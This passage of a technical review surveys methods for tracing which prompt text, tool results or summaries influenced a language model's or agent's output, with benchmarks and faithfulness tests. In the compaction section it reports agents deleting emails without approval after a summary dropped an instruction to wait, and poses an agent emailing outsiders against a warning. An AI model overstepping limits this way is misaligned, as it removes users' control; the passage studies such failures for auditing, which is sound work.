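Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, reduces this cost by treating the entire answer, or the entire reasoning, as one target. In an attention head, the contribution of an earlier token j to a later token i is αᵢⱼvⱼ. Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and vⱼ is a list of numbers that depends only on the earlier token. For a target span S, the contributions add up to

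∑_{i in S} αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ ∑_{i in S} αᵢⱼ

FlashTrace can therefore add up the attention weights first and multiply by vⱼ once. If vⱼ is a list of 4,096 numbers and the target has 1,000 tokens, this cuts the work for each earlier token from roughly 4.1 million operations to about 5,100.

FlashTrace then compares the summed contribution Z with the summed representation of the target, Y. The score is

max(0, ‖Y‖₁ − ‖Y − Z‖₁)

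where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in a list. If Y is (3, 1) and Z is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2, because taking Z away would shrink Y by 2. This measures how much of an earlier token's representation goes into the target. Pan and colleagues distinguish it from a direct causal effect and use deletion tests to check whether the two agree.

The recursion works in hops. The first pass scores the answer against everything before it. The credit that lands on each reasoning token then becomes that token's weight in the next target, which is the whole of the reasoning. Write w⁽ᵏ⁾ for the credit the prompt receives in pass k, and ρₖ for the fraction that lands on the reasoning. The prompt's final credit is

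w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁w⁽²⁾ + …

Pan and colleagues use one recursive hop in their main experiments. In the worked example, the first pass assigns 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 to p₁, p₂ and p₃ and leaves 0.80 on the reasoning. If span scores were exact weighted averages, the first hop would add 0.22, 0.10 and 0.18 to the prompt scores and leave 0.30 on g₁. The totals would then be 0.27, 0.15 and 0.28, the same as the incomplete sum for CAGE, with p₃ again narrowly first. A second hop would trace the remaining 0.30 and rank p₁ first.

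### How much FlashTrace gains from its hops

The main tests used reasoning by Qwen-3 8B, usually 100 correctly answered examples per dataset. The competing methods amounted to flat attribution, because they scored only the answer and the researchers discarded any credit they gave to the reasoning. FlashTrace did best on variable tracking, where it placed 51% to 76% of the needed tokens in the top tenth, compared with at most 25% for the other methods. Its advantage was smaller on simple retrieval, and it found only 7.5% of the needed tokens when the model had to look up eight separate facts.

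It is less clear how much of this came from the recursion. The table shows results on MorehopQA for different numbers of hops. Both measures come from deleting prompt tokens, and lower is better.

| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The paper states that one hop "significantly improves faithfulness", but its table shows almost no change. The best competing method, IFR, scored 0.146 on the first measure, so FlashTrace was already ahead without recursion. Variable tracking is a better case for the hops because the task consists of following a chain, but the paper does not report results without recursion for that task.

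For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five 80 GB GPUs, while IFR took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also tried tracing every reasoning token separately on MorehopQA. This took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72 and improved the RISE score from 0.128 to 0.116 (lower is better). The shortcut therefore loses a little accuracy, and the slower version may be the better choice for a short transcript.

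FlashTrace needs the model's weights and a lot of memory. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens of context, it used 35 GiB when it stored all the attention weights. Recomputing them when needed cut this to 13 GiB but took 42% longer.

Most of the tests also excluded wrong answers, which matters to someone investigating a mistake. Pan and colleagues ran one test without this filter, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. FlashTrace kept its lead there, with a RISE score of 0.025 against 0.040 for IFR at 4,096 tokens.

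FlashTrace works best when a few distinct passages support the output. When many tokens each contribute a little, the needed ones can drop out of the top ranks, and the method sometimes scores formatting tokens too high. Adding up the effects on a span of tokens can also hide influence. If an earlier token adds 2 to a number in one target token and subtracts 2 from the same number in another, the sum is zero even though the earlier token affected both. Pan and colleagues saw no sign that such cancellation harmed their results, but they list it as a risk.

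### Adding up every path

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found much stronger evidence for following long paths. Their method, VTRACE, is for models that answer questions about images, where the prompt includes small square patches of the image as well as text. It scores each pair of tokens by how closely the earlier token's contribution matches the change in the later token's internal state. For prompt tokens, it first subtracts the average contribution of all tokens of the same type (image or text), so a patch gets credit only for what distinguishes it from other patches.

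VTRACE then sets negative scores to zero, divides the whole table by its largest entry to get Ŵ, and adds up all paths:

R = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The factor γ controls how much weight longer paths get, and a value of 1 worked best. With that value, the formula is the same as CAGE's, and the main difference is that the shares for each span no longer add up to 1. In the worked example, the largest entry is 0.8, so VTRACE's division would multiply every link by 1.25 and a three-link path by almost 2. The three prompt sentences would get scores of 0.88, 0.34 and 0.41, which add up to 1.62. These scores can be used to rank the sources, but not to find the fraction of the answer that came from each.

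In one of the researchers' examples, the important evidence is a police officer's cap. Direct scores rank the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raises it to second. Information about the cap reached the answer through several words of the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge", each of which carried only a little of it.

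The image's share of the credit for an answer rose steadily as VTRACE included longer paths:

| Paths included | Image's share |
|---|---|
| Direct links only | 0.7% |
| Up to two links | 1.6% |
| Up to eight links | 6.2% |
| All paths | 8.5% |

Rankings based on longer paths also did better in deletion tests, where lower scores are better. Removing the indirect paths from VTRACE raised its deletion score for images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273, a larger increase than removing any other part of the method caused.

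This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' conclusion that one hop is enough, but FlashTrace's test of hops used only text. In VTRACE's direct scores, 22% of a generated token's credit goes to the token immediately before it and 58% to the previous 20, so credit has to pass through many links between tokens to reach an image at the start. One of the deletion measures also depends only on how the prompt's tokens rank by credit. Extra hops can raise the prompt's share considerably without changing that ranking, in which case the measure wouldn't improve.

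Given this disagreement, including all paths makes sense whenever the full table is available. Anyone who stops after a fixed number of hops should report how much credit remains on the model's own text. In the worked example that would be 0.30, enough to change which source ranks first.

Even when VTRACE counts all paths, text tends to get too much credit compared with images, so a final step adjusts for this. VTRACE masks all the image tokens, then all the text tokens, then both, and measures how far the probability of the response falls each time. It uses these three results to calculate a Shapley value for the image and one for the text, then rescales the image scores to match. The rescaling doesn't change how the image patches rank against each other.

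Once the method has built the table, it takes 0.24 seconds for one target and 0.26 seconds for every generated token. Across six sets of visual questions, its average deletion score for images and text was 18% better than the best competitor's. But it can miss parts of an image that the reasoning doesn't clearly mention, and in one case it credited a player and the edge of a table as well as the relevant balls.

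### Negative influence and other losses

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all discard negative influence. Suppose a prompt warns an agent not to email anyone outside the company, and the agent sends such an email anyway. The warning made the email less likely, so its score is negative, and these methods set it to zero. The warning then looks irrelevant in the graph, although an investigator would want to know that the agent had acted against it.

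Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because passing them back through many steps makes the signs keep flipping and the values grow out of control. They tested the alternatives with Qwen 3 8B on 100 MorehopQA inputs, using a deletion score where lower is better. With a scorer that replaces sentences, the standard version of CAGE scored 0.186, compared with 0.212 without normalised rows and 0.214 when it also kept negative scores. With attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, the version without normalised rows did slightly better than the standard one (0.346 against 0.351). Their claim that relaxing either rule always makes the results worse is therefore too strong, but the standard version is a sensible default. Saving the original table alongside the graph keeps the negative scores available for inspection.

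Normalising also hides how strong the influence was. In the earlier example of a fact with two copies, leave-one-out gave the prompt copy a score of 0.1 and the copy in the notes 0.2. If an unrelated sentence scored 0.3, it would get half the row's credit, even though removing both copies would lower the answer's log-probability by 3.9. This error would then carry back through the graph to every earlier step. If a row's sum is very small before normalisation, the investigator should look for duplicates before using the row.

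The last problem is that multiplying shares along a path assumes influence is linear. Suppose one sentence of the model's notes combines the warranty's end date, from a contract, with the owner's name, from a letter, and each document supplied half of the sentence. If the answer draws only on the date in this sentence, the graph still gives the letter half the credit, when its correct share is zero. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not of the model's internal computation, and this error is one result of the simplification.

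Splitting the sentence into two spans would fix this case, but larger spans make the problem worse. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses whole turns as spans when it traces conversations with agents, and a single turn can combine material from many sources.

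## Following influence across turns and tool calls

In the tests of CAGE and FlashTrace, the outside text came before the model's own text. In an agent's conversation, the two alternate. The agent might look up a booking, restate what it found, learn a new fact from the customer, call another tool and then answer. Tracing a claim backwards therefore leads to outside text at many points, including tool results that are in the transcript only because the model requested them.

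### How Tokengeist works

*Tokengeist* describes a method for tracing such conversations one turn at a time. It works with any base scorer and has seven steps:

1. Split everything before the target into sentences, and score each sentence's influence on the target.
2. Give each turn the score of its strongest sentence, and keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a kept turn is a system or user turn, stop there.
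4. If it is a tool result, follow a fixed link to the nearest earlier turn in which the model made the call. This link always has a score of 1 and needs no computation.
5. If it is the model's own turn, including a tool call, make the whole turn the new target and return to step 1, using only the text before it.
6. Go no further than eight links from the original target. When two paths reach the same turn, join them there.
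7. Prune the finished graph. For each turn, drop any link whose score is below 85% of that turn's strongest link.

If the scores were 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the cut-off in step 7 would be 0.085, so the first two links would stay. The cut-off is relative because attention scores are small and their usual size varies from one part of a conversation to another.

One of the researchers' examples is a conversation with an airline's support agent. In turn 3 the customer gives a user ID, which starts a series of lookups. A tool result in turn 9 includes a field about travel insurance. In turn 23 the customer gives a health reason for cancelling, and in turn 24 the agent combines this with the insurance field and decides the customer is eligible for a refund. A tool result confirms the cancellation in turn 27, and in turn 28 the agent writes "your travel insurance will provide a full refund".

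Flat attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, which contains nothing about insurance, so a reader couldn't use it to confirm or refute the claim. Tokengeist traces back from turn 28 to turn 24, and from there to the health reason in turn 23 and the insurance field in turn 9. It then follows the lookups back to the user ID in turn 3.

The user ID determined which booking the agent opened, but the fact about insurance entered the conversation in turn 9. An investigator should open turn 9 to check the fact. Turn 3 matters if the agent might have opened the wrong customer's record. Tool results should therefore stay in the report as possible origins, especially when they may be malicious.

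When an agent reads back a file it wrote, the fixed link wrongly leads to the call that read the file instead of the call that wrote it, unless the log connects the copy to its original. When an agent makes several calls at once, linking by call identifier is safer than linking to the nearest earlier call.

### The benchmark and the results

The researchers built a benchmark of 3,970 targets in 685 conversations. Of the conversations, 109 came from ConFETTI, a set of simulated dialogues with tool use, and 576 from TauBench, in which GPT-4.1 acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. Each target has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest chain in a graph averages 3.6 links on ConFETTI and 6.9 on TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

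Source recall is the share of the reference graph's endpoints that a trace finds. Link F1 combines the share of reference links that the trace finds with the share of the trace's links that are correct. The table averages results over four open-weight models, with average attention as the base scorer. The middle column adds the fixed tool link to flat attribution without any further scoring.

| Measure | Flat | Flat with fixed tool link | Tokengeist |
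|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, link F1 | 38.4% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| ConFETTI, source recall | 33.7% | 52.0% | 91.9% |
| TauBench, link F1 | 18.8% | 30.4% | 52.5% |
| TauBench, source recall | 15.4% | 16.2% | 86.9% |

The fixed link accounts for more than half of the gain in link F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. It adds almost nothing to source recall on TauBench, where the chains are longer and one extra link seldom reaches the end. Nearly all of the gain in source recall there comes from scoring the model's own turns again.

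Some of the gap was built into the test. Flat attribution can draw links only from the target, so it misses most links in a seven-step chain whichever scorer it uses. The instructions for the reference graphs also required every tool result to depend on the call that produced it, which is the same rule as Tokengeist's fixed link. Source recall has no penalty for naming too many turns, so a method that listed every user and system turn would score close to 100%. The recall figures therefore mean little without the link scores.

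### Steps back and turns back

On TauBench, flat methods gave a score above zero to about 70% of the reference turns one link from the target, but to under 20% of those two links away and almost none beyond three. Tokengeist gave a score above zero to more than 50% at every depth. The researchers call the failure of flat methods "provenance collapse", in which the model has already absorbed the source into a later turn, so the target has little direct connection to the source.

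The cut-off in step 2 probably exaggerates the collapse. Average attention gives every earlier token some weight, so a score of zero most likely means that the turn was not among the top three. A flat method that kept ten turns would find more sources, but also more irrelevant turns.

Sources many links back also tend to be many turns back, and models often make poor use of distant text. The next table separates the number of links from the number of turns for TauBench and shows the percentage of sources found with average attention.

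| Method and links from target | 1–4 turns back | 5–9 turns back | 10 or more turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, one link | 59.1 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| Flat, two or three links | 21.0 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Tokengeist, one link | 76.0 | 86.1 | 92.8 |
| Tokengeist, two or three links | 66.7 | 73.0 | 91.2 |

The table shows that extra links hurt flat attribution at every distance, and that recursion largely removes the losses from both extra links and distance. But these figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that extra links hurt flat attribution far more than distance does. Moving a one-link source from nearby to ten or more turns back lowers recovery by about as much as adding a link or two nearby, and the same is true on ConFETTI. The conclusion depends on sources at least four links but at most four turns away, a group the researchers describe as too small to interpret.

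In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in a separate set of 1,351 agent runs. Leave-one-out ranked the main cause of an unsafe action first in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when anything came in between. They measured only distance in the transcript, so they can't tell the two explanations apart either.

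### Other base scorers

The researchers also ran Tokengeist with ContextCite, which measures the effect of random removals, and with text similarity, which compares numerical representations of two passages' meaning. The table shows TauBench averages over the four models.

| Base scorer | Link F1, flat | Link F1, recursive | Source recall, flat | Source recall, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 18.8% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 86.9% |
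| ContextCite | 17.1% | 48.6% | 24.0% | 78.2% |
| Text similarity | 10.3% | 14.7% | 39.8% | 76.5% |

Attention is a doubtful measure of influence, but ContextCite, which scores text by removing it, recovers nearly as many of the links as attention does, so the chains are not a peculiarity of attention. This version of ContextCite is noisy, though, because each scoring call used 64 random removals, while a typical ConFETTI conversation had 77 sentences to score. It was also slower, averaging 70 seconds per TauBench target, compared with 1.2 seconds for attention.

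Text similarity uses no information about how any model works, yet it finds 76.5% of the sources when applied recursively. High source recall is therefore no evidence that the base scorer measures influence, since matching similar wording from turn to turn is often enough to get back to the user's request. Text similarity is poor at recovering the route through the intermediate turns, with a link F1 of only 14.7%, and an investigator needs that route to find which turn introduced a mistake.

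### Tracing with a substitute model

Many agents run on closed models, so an investigator often has to score the transcript with a different, open-weight model. All the results above come from such substitutes. A substitute can show where the information behind a claim was available in the conversation, but not which copy the original model used or how. If a booking number appears in both a tool result and the agent's summary of that result, GPT-4.1 may have relied on one while the substitute assigns a higher score to the other.

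To see how much this matters, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the agent's turns in some of the conversations and then each trace its own text. Recursion helped about as much as before, raising Llama's link F1 on TauBench from 32.1% to 58.7% with average attention. But the models reproduced only about half of the original tool calls, and the researchers scored only targets whose whole chain the model had written. These chains were shorter than usual, so the higher scores don't prove that a model traces its own text better.

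They also compared, for 36 turns by Llama, the attention weights from generation with those from a later replay. The weights were almost identical and gave the same ranking of source turns. When the replay left out the system prompt used during generation, the top three source turns matched those from generation in at most 8% of cases. A transcript without its system prompt is therefore a poor basis for tracing, even when the replay uses the model that generated the text.

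Closed and open models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes/no questions about short passages. The squared correlation between models, which is 1 when one model's scores perfectly predict another's, was typically 0.72 for their answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. Attention patterns agreed much more closely, at 0.90 between open models, but explained well under 1% of the variation in removal effects. Two models with similar attention may therefore still depend on different sentences, which is a reason to confirm important links by removing text.

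How well a substitute works also depends on the prompt. On the third of prompts where one segment most strongly supported the answer, Qwen2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for simple word overlap. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. If the closed model returns log-probabilities, testing a few removals on that model would show whether the substitute is reliable for a given prompt.

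Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, tested substitutes on agents. They wrote 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which policy an action followed or where one of its parameters came from. They state that the answers concern the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. A group of small open models identified the right source for 64% of the questions about GPT-4.1's actions, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole transcript.

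For parameters, the small models were right only 37% of the time and Sonnet 68%. In 73% of their errors, the small models chose a later mention of the right information. In one case, an agent found a ZIP code in a customer's order history at step 12 and reused it at step 17, but the method chose step 17. A recursive trace would continue from step 17 and might reach step 12.

In another test, with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, substitute models that matched the agent's actions more often were not consistently better at tracing. This makes sense if the task is to find where information was available, since a model can locate a ZIP code without being likely to make the same tool call.

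### How reliable the reference graphs are

Four GPT models each annotated the targets for Tokengeist's reference graphs, and the researchers generally chose a graph with exactly the same set of turns as at least one other model's graph. One person settled 52 difficult or borderline cases, but no person drew a graph from scratch. Agreement between models from one company is weaker evidence than agreement between independent annotators, because the models may make the same mistakes.

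Three of the researchers reviewed 100 graphs by GPT-5.4 and accepted 95 as correct or nearly so, although all three initially gave the same verdict on only 64. After this review they refined the instructions and had the other three models annotate every target. The 95% figure therefore applies to an earlier set of graphs, and the released ones may well be better.

The graphs also represent a reader's judgement of where information came from, which need not match what influenced the model. The model that selected the targets had instructions to prefer specific facts, such as IDs, dates and amounts, which are easier to follow than a change of plan or a gradual misunderstanding. Nearly all the long chains pass through tool calls, so the benchmark can't show how well recursion works in a long conversation without tools. The scoring models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones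 might behave differently.

Tracing by whole turns is imprecise. Suppose the agent's turn 24 had also confirmed a seat change. Step 5 would score everything in that turn, so the seat request could enter the trace of the insurance claim. Finding the right passage within a turn is difficult, and even the best versions of Tokengeist reached word-overlap scores of only 48% on ConFETTI and 40% on TauBench. For important turns, it is worth scoring only the sentence that contains the claim.

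### Choosing depth, branching and pruning

The researchers chose their settings on conversations they kept out of the main results. Link F1 stopped improving at a depth of about four links on ConFETTI and about eight on TauBench. Fixed tool links count towards the depth limit, so an agent that makes many calls needs a higher limit. If a path reaches the limit at one of the model's own turns, the report should list it as unfinished, because that turn is not an origin.

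Following two turns at each step worked slightly better than following one, and a third added almost nothing after pruning. Pruning had a much larger effect. Without it, following three turns instead of one lowered link F1 from 0.73 to 0.49, because the graph filled with weak links.

Pruning thresholds between 65% and 90% gave similar average results. For a security or compliance audit, the lower end seems better because missing a source is usually worse than reading an extra turn. If two documents jointly support a claim and one scores 80% as high as the other, the default threshold removes the lower-scoring one.

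Tokengeist scores each turn only once, so the number of scoring calls can't exceed the number of turns in the conversation. Without this limit, it would grow as kᵈ, where k is the number of turns followed at each step and d is the depth, reaching 6,561 with three turns and eight steps. With average attention, recursion took three to four times as long as flat attribution, or about a second per target. The extra time matters more with a slow scorer such as ContextCite, which took over 13 minutes for one trace.

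### When a summary has replaced the earlier turns

If compaction puts a summary in a user or system turn, Tokengeist stops tracing there and treats the summary as an original source. The investigator then has to rely on the origin label ("model"), not the turn, to identify who wrote the summary.

With a complete log, the trace can continue past the summary. The relevant sentence of the summary becomes the new target, and the context becomes the exact input to the call that wrote the summary. The trace then continues through the older turns, repeating this step at any earlier summary it reaches. Without the old text, the trace ends at the summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary can't be detected from the shortened context alone. Even with good records, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) considers reliable tracing of individual claims through paraphrases, summaries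 and memory an open problem.

Parts of a summary may have no earlier source. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on tasks in simulated apps. For each entry, they retrieved related passages from the old tool outputs and used a judge model to check whether the entry contained information from those outputs or the previous summary. The judge found no such source for 3% of exact identifiers, 68% of open to-do items and 86% of pending user requests.

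The last two figures overstate how much the summariser invented. The judge leaned towards marking entries as unsupported, and it did not count the user's original request as a source, because that request stays in the context. An investigator should count the request as a source, or an accurate restatement of the task will look like an invention.

Unsupported entries still led to failures. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Earlier outputs supported only four of those entries and contradicted three. In one run, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary changed this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. A trace that stopped at the summary would show the instruction the agent followed, but not that the summary had changed the user's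 request.

Summaries also cause failures by leaving things out, and attribution scores can't assign influence to text that is no longer there. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

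Scoring the shortened context would probably highlight the user's "continue" and the summary's description of the task, which in one session had changed from suggesting deletions to making them. Both could have influenced the agent, but the investigator can't learn from either that an instruction is missing. The investigator has to find the instruction by comparing the summary with the text it replaced, then restore it and run the agent again. When the researchers restated the instruction after the summary, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so the omission was a large part of the cause but not all of it.

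The comparison should start with instructions about how to work and what to leave alone. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped these instructions six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

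## Testing whether a trace is right

An attribution score is a prediction about what would happen if someone changed the text. If a trace ranks the contract above the user's question as the source of an answer, changing the contract should affect the answer more than changing the question does. Trace accuracy, which papers usually call faithfulness, is how well such predictions hold.

### Deletion curves

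A deletion test removes spans from highest-scoring to lowest and rescores the original output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output's score falls early. Papers usually rescale the output's score to be 1 with the full prompt and 0 with every eligible span removed.

In an invented example, a prompt has four sentences, a, b, c and d. Deleting them lowers the rescaled score by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively, regardless of the order of deletion. Trace A ranks them a, b, c, d, and trace B ranks them c, a, d, b.

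| Sentences deleted | Score left, trace A | Score left, trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The area under this curve is the usual summary. Pan and colleagues compute it as the average of the score f over all N deletions and call it RISE, after an earlier method for explaining image classifiers:

RISE = (1/N) ∑ₖ fₖ

Trace A gets 0.20 and trace B gets 0.40. Lower is better.

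RISE depends only on the order of the spans. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, or MAS, also checks the size of the scores. If rₖ is the share of the total credit that belongs to the spans still in place after k deletions, then

MAS = RISE + (1/N) ∑ₖ |fₖ − rₖ|

Suppose trace A gave the four sentences credits of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The remaining credit then matches the remaining score at every step, and MAS is also 0.20. With credits of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the order and the RISE score are the same, but MAS rises to 0.35.

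The formula printed in Pan and colleagues' paper probably contains a mistake. It uses the share of credit already deleted, which would penalise a perfect match. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test with the remaining share, and its MAS values for FlashTrace agree with the original ones.

The standard version deletes the prompt in 20 steps and replaces any rise in the curve with the lowest value so far. If a sentence made the output less likely, deleting it should raise the curve, but this rule hides the rise. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether negative scores are right.

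Order-based tests are also sensitive to small errors when many spans have similar scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives this as the reason its method, which spreads credit over many words, did less well on these tests. In the second version of trace A, an error of 0.03 is enough to swap the ranks of two neighbouring sentences.

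An insertion test starts from an empty prompt and restores the spans in order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Yuan and colleagues report both insertion and deletion tests for VTRACE. Insertion works better when a fact appears twice, because restoring one copy raises the score at once, while deleting one copy may not change it.

### Matching the test to the question

What a deletion test measures depends on what happens to the model's own text after the deletion.

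| After deleting part of the prompt, the tester… | Influence measured |
|---|---|
| keeps the reasoning fixed and rescores the answer | Direct influence on the answer |
| keeps the whole output fixed and rescores all of it | The sum of the direct influences on every part of the output |
| has the model write new reasoning and a new answer, many times | Total influence on the answer |

In the dishwasher example, the notes repeat the contract's date. A recursive trace that correctly leads back to the contract as the original source would do badly on a test of direct influence, while a flat trace that leaves out the contract would do well.

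Pan et al. and Liang et al. rescored the stored reasoning and answer together, and Walker and Ewetz rescored the original output. None of them had the model generate new text after a deletion, so their deletion results don't show that the traces predict total influence.

Rescoring the whole output gives a trace some credit for finding the sources of the reasoning, since deleting a source makes the reasoning less likely. But a long digression that never affected the answer can count more toward the score than the short step that decided it.

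A recursive trace can be tested one link at a time. If it runs from the contract to the notes to the answer, the investigator can change the contract and rescore the notes, then change the notes and rescore the answer. Both links can hold even if the contract affects one part of the notes and the answer depends on another. To test the whole route, the investigator therefore has to change the date in the contract and let the model continue from there.

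### What takes the place of deleted text

Deletion can leave text that the model would almost never see in normal use. Many tests replace the deleted words with end-of-sequence tokens, the markers that normally end a text. By the last steps of the curve, these markers may make up much of the prompt. A fall in the output's probability may then be partly due to the strange input.

*ICE* (2026) compared several ways of removing or replacing words and found that their results differed by up to 44 percentage points. It also compared each attribution with random selections of words, which did better than the attribution in 18 of 56 English setups that used deletion.

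Fluent replacement text avoids some of this. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used models to rewrite the input so it still looked like ordinary text. Different rewriting models gave consistent results, while simpler ways of replacing tokens did not.

However, new text adds its own content. *ICE* replaced some words with words from similar text, and notes that these may preserve part of the original signal and so make an attribution look less accurate than it is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that machine-written replacements can contain patterns a model responds to, such as signs of its own style.

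The same paper calls deletion tests unsuitable for language models because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. This is a good objection to using the tests to check whether a passage supports the answer, but not to using them to check whether the passage influenced it.

Replacing a name, date or figure with a specific alternative is more informative than deleting it. The investigator can change "14 March 2027" in the contract to "9 June 2028", remove the notes, and have the model write them again. If the new answer contains 9 June 2028, the date came from the contract. Deleting the date would show only that the original answer had become less likely.

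A test can also favour a scorer that works the same way. One of Walker and Ewetz's scorers replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the fall in log-probability, and their deletion test does the same to several sentences in turn. DeltaTrace matches the deletion test even more closely, because it divides up the difference between the two endpoints of the deletion curve. These are the output's log-probability with the original prompt and its log-probability when end-of-sequence tokens replace the eligible tokens.

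Repeating the test with another kind of replacement would show how much this matters. It is somewhat reassuring that CAGE's largest gain came with a scorer that uses another model's predictions as replacements, and that DeltaTrace also did well at finding planted text, which doesn't involve deletion.

### Planted answers

When a researcher plants the source of an answer, there is a known result to compare the trace with. The recovery rate is the share of planted tokens that the method ranks near the top, usually in the first tenth of the prompt:

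recovery rate = (planted tokens in the top 10%) / (all planted tokens)

The best possible result can be below 100%. If 200 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt are planted evidence, the top tenth can include at most half of them.

Pan and colleagues planted sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" among essays by Paul Graham, and chains of variable assignments among filler text. The single sentences test whether the method can ignore irrelevant text, and the chains test whether it can also find the intermediate sources. The "Unrelated sentence." distractors in Walker and Ewetz's maths problems are an easy test, because real irrelevant text is usually on the same subject as the question.

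Small changes to a recovery test can reverse its result. Liang and colleagues retested older methods on the examples Pan and colleagues released. For the variable chains, they ranked only tokens in the passage and took the answer's tokens as the target. The table shows the recovery rates for prompts with three parallel chains of two steps each.

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
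|---|---|---|
| IFR | 14% | 81% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% |

FlashTrace led by almost 50 points in the original test but came behind both of the other methods in the new one, even though it used three hops instead of one. The older methods had probably given high ranks to text outside the passage, such as the question. FlashTrace's large lead on variable tracking is therefore weak evidence that following the reasoning helps find the right assignments.

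#### Needles in long documents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested six attribution methods by planting a password in a prompt. One sentence said that the password to "the zone of Hagazin" was "Yin". Unrelated text surrounded that sentence, and the prompt ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured how much of the credit each method assigned to the system prompt, the password sentence and the question, which were designed to be the only relevant parts.

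With prompts of 10,000 tokens, every method gave more than 90% of the credit to irrelevant text. Much of that credit went to common words like "the" and to sentence breaks. The table shows the share of credit that went to relevant text for Mistral-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
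| ABO (the proposed remedy) | 45.3% | 15.4% |

AT2 favored relevant tokens more strongly in the longer prompt, even though they received a smaller share of its credit. The first row implies that about 72 tokens were relevant at either length. AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times as much credit as the average irrelevant one in the shorter prompt, and 8.2 times as much in the longer one. The share fell because the longer prompt had far more irrelevant tokens, each with a little credit.

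The share still matters to anyone who adds up token scores by passage, because a long irrelevant passage can then outrank a short relevant one. Comparing the average or highest score in each sentence reduces this problem.

The proposed remedy, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number αᵢ to the attention that every head pays to token i. It then searches for the values that minimise

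−log p(target | prompt, α) + λ ∑ᵢ σ(αᵢ)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term makes the target more likely, and the second discourages boosting tokens that don't help. The final αᵢ is the token's score.

ABO did much better than the other methods but still gave about 85% of the credit to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. Its purpose is also slightly different, because it finds tokens that would make the target more likely if they received more attention, even if the model made little use of them. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues increased the attention to a key word by hand in each of 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading that word. The model then solved 45 of them.

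Another test suggests that these methods' rankings are useful even when the shares are poor. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 95% of tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer multiple-choice questions about what was left. It got 51% right with ABO's ranking, 36% with AT2's, and 0% when every token had the same score.

All these tests use planted material, which may be simpler than the transcript under investigation. A closer check is to add an invented clause to a document in that transcript, ask the model about it, and see whether the method finds the clause.

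### Agreement

A trace is more believable if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as using a different scorer. It is better to compare two scorers with different weaknesses, such as removal and attention, than two versions of removal, which can both miss a fact that appears several times in the text. Agreement isn't proof, because both scorers may be biased towards recent text.

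Rewording a source without changing its facts should leave its rank roughly the same. If the rank drops sharply, the scorer may have been matching words.

Span size matters most when a substitute model did the scoring. Chlenski and colleagues compared how removing the same text affected different models, and found a median squared correlation of 0.45 for sentences but 0.17 for single words. A substitute's scores for single words are therefore a poor guide to how removing those words would affect the original model.

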